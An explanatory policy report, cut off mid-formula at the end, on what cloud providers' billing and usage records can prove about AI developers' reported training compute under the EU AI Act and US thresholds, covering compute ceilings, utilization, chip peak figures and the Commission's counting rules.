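# What cloud rental records can and cannot prove about an AI developer's reported training compute

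## What developers report and what cloud providers record

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to produce an AI model. Developers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. Governments care about the count because it is a rough guide to how capable a model will be, and because a developer can estimate it before training starts. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, gives both reasons.

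Developers supply their own figures for training compute. Many train on chips they rent from a cloud provider such as Microsoft Azure, Amazon Web Services or Google Cloud, and the provider keeps its own records of how many chips each customer had and for how long. Researchers have proposed checking developers' figures against these records. But a developer reports operations for one model, while a cloud provider bills for hardware and time. Calculating the reported figure from the bill requires several quantities that may appear in neither the report nor the bill.

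### From chips to operations

As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six FLOP per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text therefore needs about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Erben and colleagues call this approach parameter-based. The alternative, hardware-based approach starts from the chips used and how long they ran, and cloud records can provide data for it.

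FLOP, the total number of floating-point operations, is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, the number performed per second. A cluster running at 10^20 FLOP/s would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 FLOP.

Accelerators are chips built for AI work, and the best known are Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Cloud providers rent them by time, so the natural unit is the accelerator-hour. Renting 1,000 accelerators for 24 hours comes to 24,000 accelerator-hours. A chip's peak throughput is the most operations per second it can do in a given number format, according to its specification. For the H100, a common Nvidia accelerator, that is about 989 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and roughly twice as much with 8-bit ones. An H100 can therefore do at most about 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour at 16 bits.

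In real training, chips run well below their peak speed because they spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Utilization (model FLOP utilization, or MFU) is the number of operations the model's mathematics requires, divided by the number the chips could perform at peak speed in the same time. An H100 can perform about 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour at peak, so if training required 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP from it in that hour, utilization was 40%.

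Hardware utilization, or HFU, is the share of peak that all executed operations take up, including repeated ones. Operations are repeated because training produces many intermediate results that the chips soon need again. Storing these results takes memory, so engineers often have the chips discard and recompute them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of an operator who declares a run of 10^25 FLOP when the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. At that ratio, 40% utilization corresponds to 60% hardware utilization. The ratio is on the high side, since two of the six FLOP in the rule of thumb go into producing the intermediate results, and repeating all of that work once adds only a third. An honest engineer could quote either number for the same run, and the counting rules of the relevant law determine which one belongs in a report.

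### Why developers report training compute

The strongest reason at present is the EU's AI Act. The Act calls a model's developer its "provider", which does not mean a cloud provider. Under Article 51, in the July 2026 consolidation on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model counts as having high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, unless the developer can show otherwise. The model is then classed as having systemic risk, and its developer must evaluate it, mitigate its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. Article 52 gives the developer two weeks to notify the Commission after the model meets the condition, or after it becomes known that it will. The developer must also keep technical documentation, which includes the training time and the computational resources used in training, for example in FLOP, according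 to the list in *AI Act Documents*, an online copy of the law.

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties only since 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. It can demand information, ask for access to a model, require measures against risk and fine a developer up to 3% of its global annual turnover. According to the European Commission, it can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Mätzler, a lawyer, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (December 2026) that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, told Euractiv that the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). She did not list training compute, but Mätzler reads the requests as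 a sign that the Office expects developers to have checked whether their models meet the systemic-risk criteria.

Article 91 lets the Commission request documents from the developer of a model, but not from its cloud provider. The developer faces fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. An official who doubted a compute figure could presumably ask for the developer's cloud invoices, since the article covers any additional information necessary to assess compliance, but the invoices would then come from the developer whose figure is in doubt.

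The United States had a federal reporting threshold until January 2025, when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. The order, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to report the training of models above 10^26 operations. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes the order's requirements for cloud providers, which were to identify their foreign customers and tell the Department of Commerce when one of them trained a model of that size. The department proposed rules for the foreign customers in early 2024. Domestic developers were to report for themselves, with no cloud provider to confirm their reports.

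Heim and colleagues estimate that 10^26 operations would take around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% utilization. They do not state the peak throughput they assumed. Using the 16-bit figure of 989 trillion FLOP/s gives about 38,000 chips, so the estimate depends heavily on the choice of peak even when utilization is fixed. The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations would require a tenth as many chips under the same assumptions.

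State laws have since adopted the 10^26 figure. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and that an Illinois law, SB 315, starts in 2027. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) reports that New York's RAISE Act uses the same number and takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it is not yet in force as of December 2026. In both California and New York, the threshold determines which models the law covers, and the developers of those models must publish safety frameworks and report incidents. A developer just under the threshold therefore has a reason to undercount its compute, and neither law gives cloud providers a standing duty to correct the figure.

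### What the cloud provider has on file

The fullest inventory of these records is still the one by Heim and colleagues. They drew it from large and small cloud providers' privacy policies and public documents, and from conversations with providers, including six interviews between October 2023 and February 2024. For each category of data, they say whether providers already collect it and how a customer might get around it. The workarounds are based on their judgement rather than on attempts to fool a working system.

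Billing data shows the hardware configuration a customer requested and the hours of use. Every provider collects it to charge customers. Heim and colleagues rate it as highly difficult or impossible for a customer to alter, which is plausible because the provider generates the record and the customer never holds it. However, customer identity records (names, addresses, card details, internet addresses) are much easier to fake, so one developer could appear as several customers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls completeness the principal limitation of a provider's billing records, because they leave out chips that a developer owns and anything it rents from other providers.

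Some of the largest developers are not ordinary cloud customers. Google trains on its own infrastructure, and Heim and colleagues note that OpenAI has a partnership with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon and Google. Heim and colleagues want the same record-keeping to apply when a company supplies compute to itself. But an internal allocation log is easier to tamper with than billing data, because it involves only one party instead of two with different interests.

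Cloud providers already measure power consumption and traffic between machines at the level of the cluster, a group of linked computers that work on a job together, to keep the equipment healthy. Node-level data come from inside a single computer, or node, which usually holds several accelerators. They show how busy each accelerator's cores are and how much of its memory bandwidth is in use. Existing tools can collect these data, and some providers do. Heim and colleagues expect that customers could modify their workloads to avoid certain checks at both levels, probably with some loss of performance. The measurements would still be accurate but would give a false impression of the work. Data from both levels are also used for workload classification, which means inferring from technical signals whether chips were training a model, running one or doing something else.

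Workload-level data is the customer's code, training data and training-run settings. Cloud services are designed so that the provider typically cannot retain or inspect this data, and customers would be unlikely to accept any other arrangement. Yet only this category would directly show which model a given operation contributed to. Heim and colleagues see some promise in confidential computing, which uses special hardware to let a customer prove a chosen fact about a computation while keeping the rest secret. When they wrote, nobody had fully validated these techniques in production.

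A check that must work with any provider therefore has to rely on billing records, and what those records mean depends on the type of rental. With on-demand rental, the customer pays for machines in units of seconds to hours and can return them when the work stops. With reserved rental, the customer commits for days or months and pays whether or not it uses the chips. Suppose a training project uses 1,000 accelerators over 30 days, but a fault halts the work for a week. A reservation would show 720,000 accelerator-hours, while an on-demand customer who returned the machines for that week would show 552,000 for the same training. On-demand hours are therefore closer to actual use, though they still include any time the customer kept an idle machine. But developers tend to reserve capacity for large training runs, which need thousands of linked chips for months. Outsiders also cannot look up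 what a billed hour means at a particular company because, as Heim and colleagues point out, no major provider publishes its exact procedures for allocating, measuring and invoicing use.

### Proposals to check the report against the records

Heim and colleagues sketch how a developer's reported compute could be checked. Under their proposal, the law requires a developer to report its compute, or to notify the government before it trains above a threshold. The developer also tells its cloud provider what it used the chips for, such as training several small models and no large one. The cloud provider compares this with the usage it recorded and flags any inconsistency for investigation. Heim and colleagues liken this to a selective tax audit, in which spot checks would be enough for less risky activity, and regulators could ask for more when there is credible evidence that someone has trained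 a large model without reporting it. Erben and colleagues also see it as an advantage of compute thresholds that cloud providers might be able to verify usage without seeing proprietary information.

Measuring compute use is called compute accounting, a term authors use in two senses. For Heim and colleagues, it means estimating how much compute a customer consumed. Without information about the work, this gives only an upper limit for any single model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) uses the term for a much more demanding process, which requires a developer to have every workload in its data centres verified and the operations to add up to the total capacity, leaving none for a hidden run. Recomputation complicates this second kind of accounting. In the example from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an honest declaration of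 10^25 FLOP would leave another 0.5 × 10^25 FLOP of real chip activity unexplained.

The most concrete procedure comes from export control. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose "compute provisioning audits", in which a cloud provider adds up the compute it has supplied to each customer. It first gathers allocation logs and billing or usage records, along with measurements of utilization or power where it has them. Then it applies a formula:

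Compute (FLOP) = peak FLOP per second × utilization × active seconds × number of accelerators

The provider adds up the results for all of a customer's jobs and compares them with the accelerator-hours it billed. It reports the totals twice a year to either accredited auditors or the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls. The authors rate the method as novel, moderately effective and relatively invasive. They think it would probably need a platform for cloud providers to share information, because a customer could split its work among several providers.

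The audits would enforce a possible future cap on how much compute foreign cloud providers may sell to certain customers, rather than check developers' reports. No such cap exists. Avellar and Grunewald write that, as of July 2026, US export rules did not directly regulate cloud access, and a bill to allow it, the Remote Access Security Act, was still before Congress. The same arithmetic would work for checking developers' reports, but it would have the same weakness. Where a provider cannot measure utilization, Avellar and Grunewald let it infer the total from power consumption, or multiply billed accelerator-hours by a default utilization, for which they give no value.

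A regulator setting a cap can choose a default utilization and announce it in advance so that customers can plan around it. Someone checking a developer's report can't rely on a default, because the real utilization is part of what is in dispute. Suppose a developer rents 3,000 H100s for 90 days. The bill is the same at 30% or 50% utilization, but the formula gives about 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP at 30%, which is below the EU's threshold, and about 1.15 × 10^25 at 50%, which is above it.

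## Why the records give a ceiling and not an estimate

A change in utilization alone moved the 3,000 rented H100s across the EU's threshold. A rental record doesn't show utilization. It also doesn't show how much of the rented time the chips spent working, or how much of that work went into a particular model. A checker needs all three quantities to calculate the model's training compute from the record.

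### From the bill to the model

The record does settle one number. The most a customer could have computed on its rented capacity is:

Ceiling = accelerators × rented seconds × peak FLOP/s

Three more factors lead from there to the compute that went into one model:

Training compute = ceiling × active share × project share × utilization

The active share is the fraction of rented time when the chips do productive work. If a reserved cluster is idle for three days out of thirty, its active share is at most 0.9. The project share is the fraction of that productive time spent on work that counts towards the reported model. If the cluster spends half its productive time answering users' questions with an older model, the project share is at most 0.5. Utilization is measured only over the time spent on the project, so the formula doesn't count any loss twice.

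Each factor lies between 0 and 1, because chips can't work for more hours than the customer rented them, a project can't use more than all of that working time, and a chip can't exceed its peak speed. The training compute on that capacity therefore can't exceed the ceiling, whatever the values of the three factors.

A lower bound is much harder to get. The customer may have used the chips for something else entirely, in which case the project share is zero and so is the training compute, however efficiently the chips ran. Ruling this out takes a floor, meaning a minimum that someone has shown or assumed. One floor is not enough, because any factor that could be zero brings the whole product down to zero. With floors for all three, the records show that a report is too low exactly when:

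Reported figure < ceiling × active-share floor × project-share floor × utilization floor

If the reported figure is at or above the product on the right, and no higher than the ceiling, some permitted combination of the three factors makes it correct, so a checker with no further information cannot prove underreporting. In practice, it is easier to express the report as a percentage of the ceiling and compare that with the product of the floors. If each factor has a floor of 50%, the product is 12.5%, so a report as low as 12.5% of the ceiling would still pass.

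Erben and colleagues describe hardware-based estimates that use a similar formula, but with the GPUs and duration of the training run itself, so someone has already separated the run from the company's other work. The method works well with that information. In a comparison of 23 hardware-based estimates with parameter-based ones, the two differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. A cloud bill instead gives the GPUs and duration of a rental, which may have covered one training run, many, or none.

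Some researchers publish a ceiling for their own work and label it as one. *Piccolo* (2026), a paper on AI models for decision-making, reports 647 training attempts that together used Alibaba accelerators for about 6,300 hours. At a reference speed of 123 trillion FLOP/s, that is 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP. The authors call this figure "peak-equivalent" and note that the number of operations actually executed depends on the throughput the chips achieved. The total also includes all the exploratory attempts, so it would overstate the compute behind any one of them even if the chips had run at full speed.

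### One bill, two possible models

Suppose a developer rents 16,384 H100s for 90 days. The number of chips is realistic, since Meta used as many to train its Llama 3.1 405B model, according to Erben and colleagues. Ninety days are 7,776,000 seconds, and the bill comes to about 35.4 million accelerator-hours. If the developer trains with 16-bit numbers, the peak is 989 trillion FLOP/s per chip and the ceiling is:

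16,384 × 7,776,000 × 989 × 10^12 ≈ 1.26 × 10^26 FLOP

Now suppose faults and setup take up a tenth of the rented time, so the active share is 0.9. The developer spends a fifth of the remaining time on the model it will report and the rest on other models, unrelated research and serving customers, so the project share is 0.2. Utilization is 0.4, the middle of the 20% to 60% range that Erben and colleagues give as typical for language models. The product of these three factors is 0.072, which puts the model's training compute at about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold of 10^25.

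If the developer instead devotes all of the working time to the reported model, the project share is 1 and the other factors stay the same. The product is then 0.36, and the training compute is about 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, more than four times the threshold. The provider's billing record is identical in both cases, with the same chips, dates and 35.4 million hours.

A dishonest developer could therefore train the larger model and report 9 × 10^24. The gap between the ceiling and the report would be about 1.17 × 10^26 FLOP, or 93% of the ceiling. An honest developer of the smaller model would have the same gap, so the gap does not prove that the report is false. Even a developer that put everything into one model and reported it correctly would leave a gap of 64%, because of the lost time and the 40% utilization.

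The ceiling in this example is close to a figure in Shavit (2023). *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposes that inspectors examine samples of chips for traces of forbidden training runs. It lists a hypothetical trillion-parameter model that takes 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP to train, which it says would take 1.47 million H100-days, the same as renting 16,384 chips for 90 days. The numbers agree because Shavit assumes that training uses every operation the chips can perform, and rounds the peak to 10^15 FLOP/s. At 40% utilization, the same model would take about 3.7 million H100-days.

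Shavit calls the assumption of full use conservative, and it is when the aim is to decide how many chips to inspect. A cheat who needs fewer chips is harder to find, so inspectors who assume perfect efficiency will examine enough chips to catch even a very efficient one. But a regulator who used the same assumption to estimate how much compute went into a reported model would be unfair to the developer, because the regulator would be counting all downtime and delays in moving data as hidden training.

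### What the ceiling does prove

The rented chips alone cannot account for a reported figure above the ceiling. If the developer in the example reported 2 × 10^26 FLOP of 16-bit training, either the figure would be too high or the developer would have done some of the training on other chips. Either finding would be useful to a regulator, who may not know about the other chips.

A ceiling can also show that a customer did not cross a threshold on the chips it rented. Reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP takes at least 2.8 million H100-hours at 16 bits, or about 1,300 chips for 90 days. A customer that rented 1,000 H100s for that long has a ceiling of 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP, so it cannot have crossed the threshold on those chips with 16-bit training, however efficiently it used them. The provider can work this out without looking at the customer's code. For small projects, the margin is so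 wide that errors hardly matter. The total in *Piccolo* is less than 1/3,000 of the threshold, so even a tenfold error in the chips' peak speed would not change the conclusion.

A customer above the threshold can try to lower its ceiling by proving that the chips spent some of their time on other work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a version of compute accounting based on this idea, in which a data centre operator shows that too few unverified operations or hours remain for a forbidden training run. The developer in the example would have to account for about 92% of its accelerator-hours to bring its ceiling below 10^25 FLOP. If it proved that 70% of the hours went to serving users, the ceiling would still be 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

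If the developer accounts for operations, even a complete, verified list could leave most of the ceiling unexplained, because chips running at 40% utilization perform far fewer operations than their peak allows. Accounting for hours avoids this, but then the checker must be confident that nobody ran a second job on the same chips during those hours. Limiting how fast a group of chips can exchange data with anything outside the group is one way to get that confidence. The same report describes this as a negative claim, because it shows that the chips could not have taken part in a large joint training run, whatever else they were doing.

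### Using the ceiling to decide whom to look at

Heim and colleagues see screening as the main use of such figures. A cloud provider can calculate a ceiling for every customer from billing data it already has, set aside those who could not have trained a model above the threshold, and look more closely at the rest. They expect few customers at any one provider to need that closer look. The ceiling suits this first step because, if the records are complete and the peak is right, the provider will never set aside a customer that crossed the threshold. The only errors will be flagging customers that had many chips but did no large training run.

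The number of such mistakes depends on the threshold. Heim and colleagues had in mind the 10^26 operations of President Biden's executive order. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, and a screening rule should assume that customers use their chips at full capacity. Renting 1,300 H100s for three months would then be enough to put a customer on the list. Many companies that only run AI models for their users presumably rent that much, so the EU would have a longer list and more follow-up work.

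Long rentals make this worse because the ceiling rises for as long as the customer keeps the chips. Renting about 320 H100s for a year also gives a ceiling of 10^25. The provider can limit the effect by looking only at a fixed window. Erben and colleagues write that recent large training runs usually lasted two to four months and that runs of more than a year are unlikely. A twelve-month window would therefore cover almost any single run, although it could miss some of the training of a model that its developer keeps updating for years.

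Providers also need to track how fast a customer can compute. If a customer rents 16,384 H100s for five days and then continues training its model with a competitor, its ceiling at the original provider is only about 7 × 10^24 FLOP. But a cluster of that size could pass 10^25 FLOP in just over a week, which is a reason to ask what the customer was doing. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend estimating both the rate and the total.

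### Measured use is also an upper bound

A provider cannot escape these limits by measuring what the chips did. Heim and colleagues distinguish a theoretical compute budget, calculated from the customer's hardware and how long the customer had it, from an empirical one, based on measurements such as how busy the accelerators' cores were. They say that both give upper bounds. A theoretical budget mainly limits what the customer could have computed in total. An empirical budget is closer to the actual amount, but the provider cannot know whether every measured operation contributed to a particular workload.

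Measurements help determine two of the three factors, the active share and utilization, but not the project share. Even with perfect measurements, the provider in the example would count about 4.5 × 10^25 operations whether the reported model used all of them or only a fifth. This assumes that the chips repeated no operations and that the developer's other work also ran at 40% utilization.

Heim and colleagues calculate the theoretical budget by multiplying peak performance by the time available and an assumed average utilization. This makes the number more realistic, but it is no longer a ceiling, because a customer can exceed the average. At the 34% utilization they use elsewhere, the 16,384 chips would have a budget of 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A developer that spent 90% of the rented time on one model at 45% utilization would have used 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A provider that wants to clear customers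 therefore has to assume 100% utilization.

### When the ceiling itself is wrong

The argument so far holds only for the capacity in the record. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) contains an early version of the ceiling argument with this condition. OpenAI had received $500 million of cloud credits from Microsoft, and according to the paper, these would put a hard cap on the size of its training runs if they were its entire computing budget. Chips that a developer owns, or rents from another provider, raise the true limit without changing the record.

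A regulator could add up a developer's ceilings across all providers if it can recognise the same customer at each one. Heim and colleagues argue that splitting a run to stay under a threshold is harder than it sounds. If the threshold is slightly above today's largest models, the next generation will need roughly ten times as much compute, so its developer would have to spread the work over more than ten providers, and few providers have large enough clusters. This is a good argument for models far above a threshold, but it doesn't help much with a model that needs 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, because splitting the run between two providers is enough to keep each share below the EU's threshold of 10^25.

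Developers can also buy the results of computation instead of renting chips. A developer might pay another company for synthetic data, which is training material generated by an AI model, or use a competitor's model over the internet to grade its own model's answers. These operations run on another company's hardware, and Erben and colleagues list this as a limitation of hardware-based measurement. If the counting rules include such operations, a developer can honestly report more compute than the ceiling.

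Starting from an existing model has a similar effect. The total in *Piccolo* allows an average of at most about 4.3 × 10^18 FLOP for each of the 647 attempts. *Piccolo* describes the attempts as part of a 27B campaign, which presumably refers to models with 27 billion parameters. By the rule of thumb of six FLOP per parameter per token, an average attempt could have covered about 27 million tokens, far too few to train a model of that size from scratch. The attempts must have adapted an existing model, and the accelerator-hours don't include the compute used to train it.

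Missing capacity matters much less when the accusation is that a report is too low. Suppose a regulator has established floors for all three factors on the rented chips, and the resulting minimum is above the developer's figure. Finding more chips elsewhere could only add to the true total, so the developer's figure would still be too low. It could, however, undermine the floor for the project share if the regulator had set that floor by assuming the developer had nowhere else to train its model.

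### Choosing the peak

The ceiling also depends on peak throughput, and a single chip has several peak figures. NVIDIA lists the SXM version of the H100, the one in most large training clusters, at 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers and 3,958 trillion for 8-bit numbers, both marked with an asterisk. *H100*, a specification page for the University of Tübingen's computing cluster, explains that the asterisk means "with sparsity" and that the values are half as high without it. Sparsity here means that the chip skips multiplications by zero in a model where half the parameters have been set to zero in a regular pattern. The higher figures include the skipped multiplications. Calculations for training usually use the dense figures, which exclude them.

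The table applies four of these peaks to the same rental of 16,384 chips for 90 days. The PCIe version in the top row is a slower H100 that fits into standard servers.

| Version and number format | Peak (trillion FLOP/s) | Ceiling (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| H100 PCIe, 16-bit, dense | 756 | 9.6 × 10^25 |
| H100 SXM, 16-bit, dense | 989 | 1.26 × 10^26 |
| H100 SXM, 8-bit, dense | 1,979 | 2.5 × 10^26 |
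| H100 SXM, 8-bit, with sparsity | 3,958 | 5.0 × 10^26 |

The highest ceiling is more than five times the lowest. For 16-bit training, the ceiling for PCIe chips is just below the threshold of 10^26 operations in California's and New York's laws, and the ceiling for SXM chips is above it. The provider knows which version it rented out, since billing data includes the hardware configuration. It normally doesn't know the number format, because the customer's software sets it. Some software even changes the format during a job. NVIDIA (2022) describes an H100 feature that switches between 8-bit and 16-bit calculations in each layer of a model.

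A provider that does not know the format has to use the 8-bit peak to be safe, which doubles the ceiling. For the customer with 1,000 H100s for 90 days, the ceiling would rise to about 1.5 × 10^25, and the records could no longer show that the customer stayed below the EU's threshold. Erben and colleagues likewise recommend using the peak for the smallest format when a chip handles several at once, and accepting that the result may be too high.

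Heim and colleagues estimate that 10^26 operations would take 60,000 H100s, but none of the dense 16-bit peaks in the table gives that result. On their assumptions, that many SXM chips would perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations, and the slower PCIe chips would perform 1.2 × 10^26. A total of 10^26 would require a peak of about 630 trillion FLOP/s per chip. They may have rounded the number of chips up, since they wanted to show the scale of such a run.

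Lawmakers could write a chip's peak speed into the rules. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, defines an "H100-equivalent" as 989 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits, or as 15,824 on a scale that multiplies a chip's dense speed, in trillions of FLOP/s, by the length of the numbers in bits. The scale treats an 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit one, so an H100 scores almost the same in either format. This is sensible for comparing chips, but the draft's training limits and the EU's threshold are in plain FLOP. A developer that switches to 8-bit numbers can perform twice as many operations on the same number of H100-equivalents, so a ceiling based on the 16-bit definition would be too low.

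The cautious choice of peak also depends on what the checker is trying to prove. A high peak is safe for clearing a customer, because it can only make the ceiling too high, but it can lead to a false accusation if the checker uses it to calculate a minimum. Suppose a regulator takes a utilization floor of 30% from published 16-bit training runs and applies it to the 8-bit peak of 1,979 trillion FLOP/s. It would then assume that every working chip performed at least 594 trillion useful operations per second, when the evidence supports only 297 trillion. The resulting minimum for the developer's training compute would be twice as high as it should be, and an honest report could fall below it.

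## Which operations the reported figure is meant to include

The developer's reported figure depends on which operations the developer has to count. Besides training the final model, a project's chips generate data, run failed experiments and repeat calculations to save memory. A counting rule may leave out any of these, but the cloud provider bills for all of them. A developer can therefore follow the rule exactly and still report far fewer operations than its chips performed.

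### The Commission's counting rule

The most important text for the EU's threshold is the annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (18 July 2025). No later version seems to have replaced the guidelines by December 2026. They don't bind developers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the AI Act, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

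Developers should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. That includes pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, and fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller selection. It also includes generating synthetic data, unless the data are publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100. A developer that builds on the weights (trained parameters) of existing models must also count the compute used to produce them.

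The Commission also lists compute that developers may leave out:

- generating synthetic data that anyone can access, since nobody may be able to tell it from other public data
- evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), if they only diagnose the model
- experiments that help only through what people learn from them, including failed attempts to make synthetic data
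- training a "parent" model for distillation, in which a new model learns from an existing one's outputs
- training auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores answers during training
- recomputing intermediate results to save memory

Under the guidelines, this compute "need not be included", so developers may count it or leave it out. Two developers with identical projects could therefore report different totals and both comply.

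One model can have two correct training compute totals. The developer uses the cumulative figure described above to test whether the model crosses the systemic-risk threshold. But for a model without systemic risk, the guidelines define training compute as only the compute that directly contributes to parameter updates, which excludes synthetic data generation. If the developer's technical documentation follows that definition, an auditor who compares its figure with the rental records will find a larger gap than with the cumulative figure.

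### Two formulas and a 30% margin

Developers can choose how to estimate the total. The guidelines' hardware-based formula multiplies the number of chips, the seconds of use, peak FLOP/s and utilization, the same four quantities as in Avellar and Grunewald's formula. The architecture-based method multiplies the number of training passes by the operations in each pass. For large language models that use all their parameters on every token, the guidelines accept the rule of thumb of six FLOP per parameter per token.

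An example in the guidelines shows how much the hardware formula's result depends on the assumed utilization. The developer of an image model had published a figure of 200,000 hours on A100s, an older Nvidia chip. The Commission assumed a peak of 300 trillion FLOP/s and 50% utilization, which gives 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP. That is just above 10^23, the level the Commission treats as a sign that a model is general-purpose. At 40% utilization, the same hours would give 8.6 × 10^22, which is below that level. The Commission was only illustrating the method, but an auditor working from a cloud bill would also have to choose a utilization figure.

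The guidelines do not define "GPU utilisation" in this formula. It should logically mean model FLOP utilization, since developers need not count recomputation. A developer that enters hardware utilization instead will include the recomputed operations in its reported figure.

*Thomson* (2026), a technical report on two language models, applies the formula to each stage of training. For the larger model, it estimates 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP on chips that could have performed 7.1 × 10^23 at peak, an average utilization of about 65%. Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as typical. The developers took the utilization values from measurements on their smaller model, and a uniform 30% would have given less than half the total. The training may have been efficient, or the measurements may have included repeated operations. The explanation doesn't affect whether the model reaches the EU's threshold, since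 even the peak figure is far below it.

The architecture-based formula has fewer uncertain inputs, but it leaves out the computation used to compare tokens with each other, which grows with the length of the text. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the simple formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation, a difference of about 6%. They recommend the detailed calculation for models that train mainly on texts of more than 100,000 tokens. For models that activate only some of their parameters for each token, the formula should use the number of active parameters. If a developer reports 40 billion active parameters and an auditor enters the model's full 600 billion, the auditor's estimate will be 15 times too high.

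Whichever method a developer uses, its estimate must be accurate, in its own best judgement, to within 30% of the reported figure. A report of 10^25 FLOP is acceptable if the true total is between 0.7 × 10^25 and 1.3 × 10^25, so a report can be up to 23% below the true total. The Commission says it allows this margin because precise estimates are difficult to make, for example when training is still under way. The wording doesn't clearly stop a developer that knows its exact total from reporting close to the lowest figure allowed, but the developer must document its assumptions and uncertainties and would have trouble justifying that choice.

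### Whether an operation belongs to one model

Erben and colleagues were among the experts who advised the Commission on the guidelines. They would count an operation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. This is meant to separate work on one model from work that any developer could reuse.

One test case is AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching through possible continuations to choose each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took about 10^11. The search counts toward training compute because the moves were useful for reflecting what the system could do at that point. Leaving it out would make the total more than 500 times smaller.

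Auxiliary models are harder to classify. To fine-tune Tülu 405B, an open language model from the research institute AllenAI, the developers had several models answer a set of prompts and another model grade the answers, then trained Tülu to prefer the better ones. Erben and colleagues would leave out the answering and grading, because other developers could reuse the results. They would count the step that calculates how likely Tülu itself was to give each answer, because those numbers are useless for any other model. That calculation and the training on these answers together took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, compared with roughly 4 × 10^25 for the original model. The distinction therefore hardly affects Tülu's total, but almost all of AlphaGo Zero's total depends on it.

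Erben and colleagues disagree with the Commission about synthetic data. They would leave out the compute used to generate reusable data, partly because they think a company that makes its own data should not have to report more compute than one that buys it. They acknowledge that this is hard to reconcile with the AI Act, since one of its recitals (the explanatory passages before the articles) includes synthetic data generation in cumulative compute. The Commission's rule is closer to the law, but it depends on whether the developer publishes the data, which has no effect on what the model learned from them.

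The difference can be even larger when a developer combines existing models. Suppose it merges ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one that sends each token to the most suitable parts. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest contribution, 10^25, because combining models does not add their capabilities together. Under the Commission's rule, the total appears to be 10^26. Erben and colleagues concede that developers could exploit their version to hide compute, but had seen no evidence of it.

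Which operations are counted matters more now than when the EU drafted the AI Act. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pre-training then made up 90% to 99% of training compute, so including or excluding everything else could change the total only slightly. Developers now rely much more on synthetic data, distillation, reward models and training for reasoning, all of which can take a lot of compute.

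### Discarded work and repeated work

The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, excludes compute used on abandoned versions and branches of a model, because the final model doesn't explicitly include information from them. Erben and colleagues agree, and compare these experiments to earlier research that benefits the whole field. The Commission's exclusion is somewhat narrower. It covers only experiments that help through lessons people learn, so if a developer uses an abandoned model to write private training data for its successor, the compute for writing those data counts.

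The opposite rule would count discarded branches too. A developer may need several failed attempts to find the settings for a successful run, so the final model benefits from them. Counting them would also give developers less opportunity to exclude useful work by labeling it as discarded. The rule would be easier for an auditor to apply using hardware records, which don't distinguish failed runs from successful ones. But one experiment may inform five later models, and the rule would have to specify whether to divide its compute among them or count it in full for each. Counting failures could also discourage developers from running careful tests before a large training run.

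There is a similar disagreement about recomputation. The Forum excludes it because the repeated operations only save memory and don't make the model more capable. If they counted, a developer with less memory per chip would report more compute than another that trained the same model on the same data. The argument for counting them is that the chips do perform them, so a total that includes them is easier to compare with outside measurements.

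The amount of repetition depends on the software. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) describes a method that repeats only part of the calculations that compare tokens with each other. The ratio of executed to required operations is then approximately:

Executed / required ≈ 1 + s / 6h

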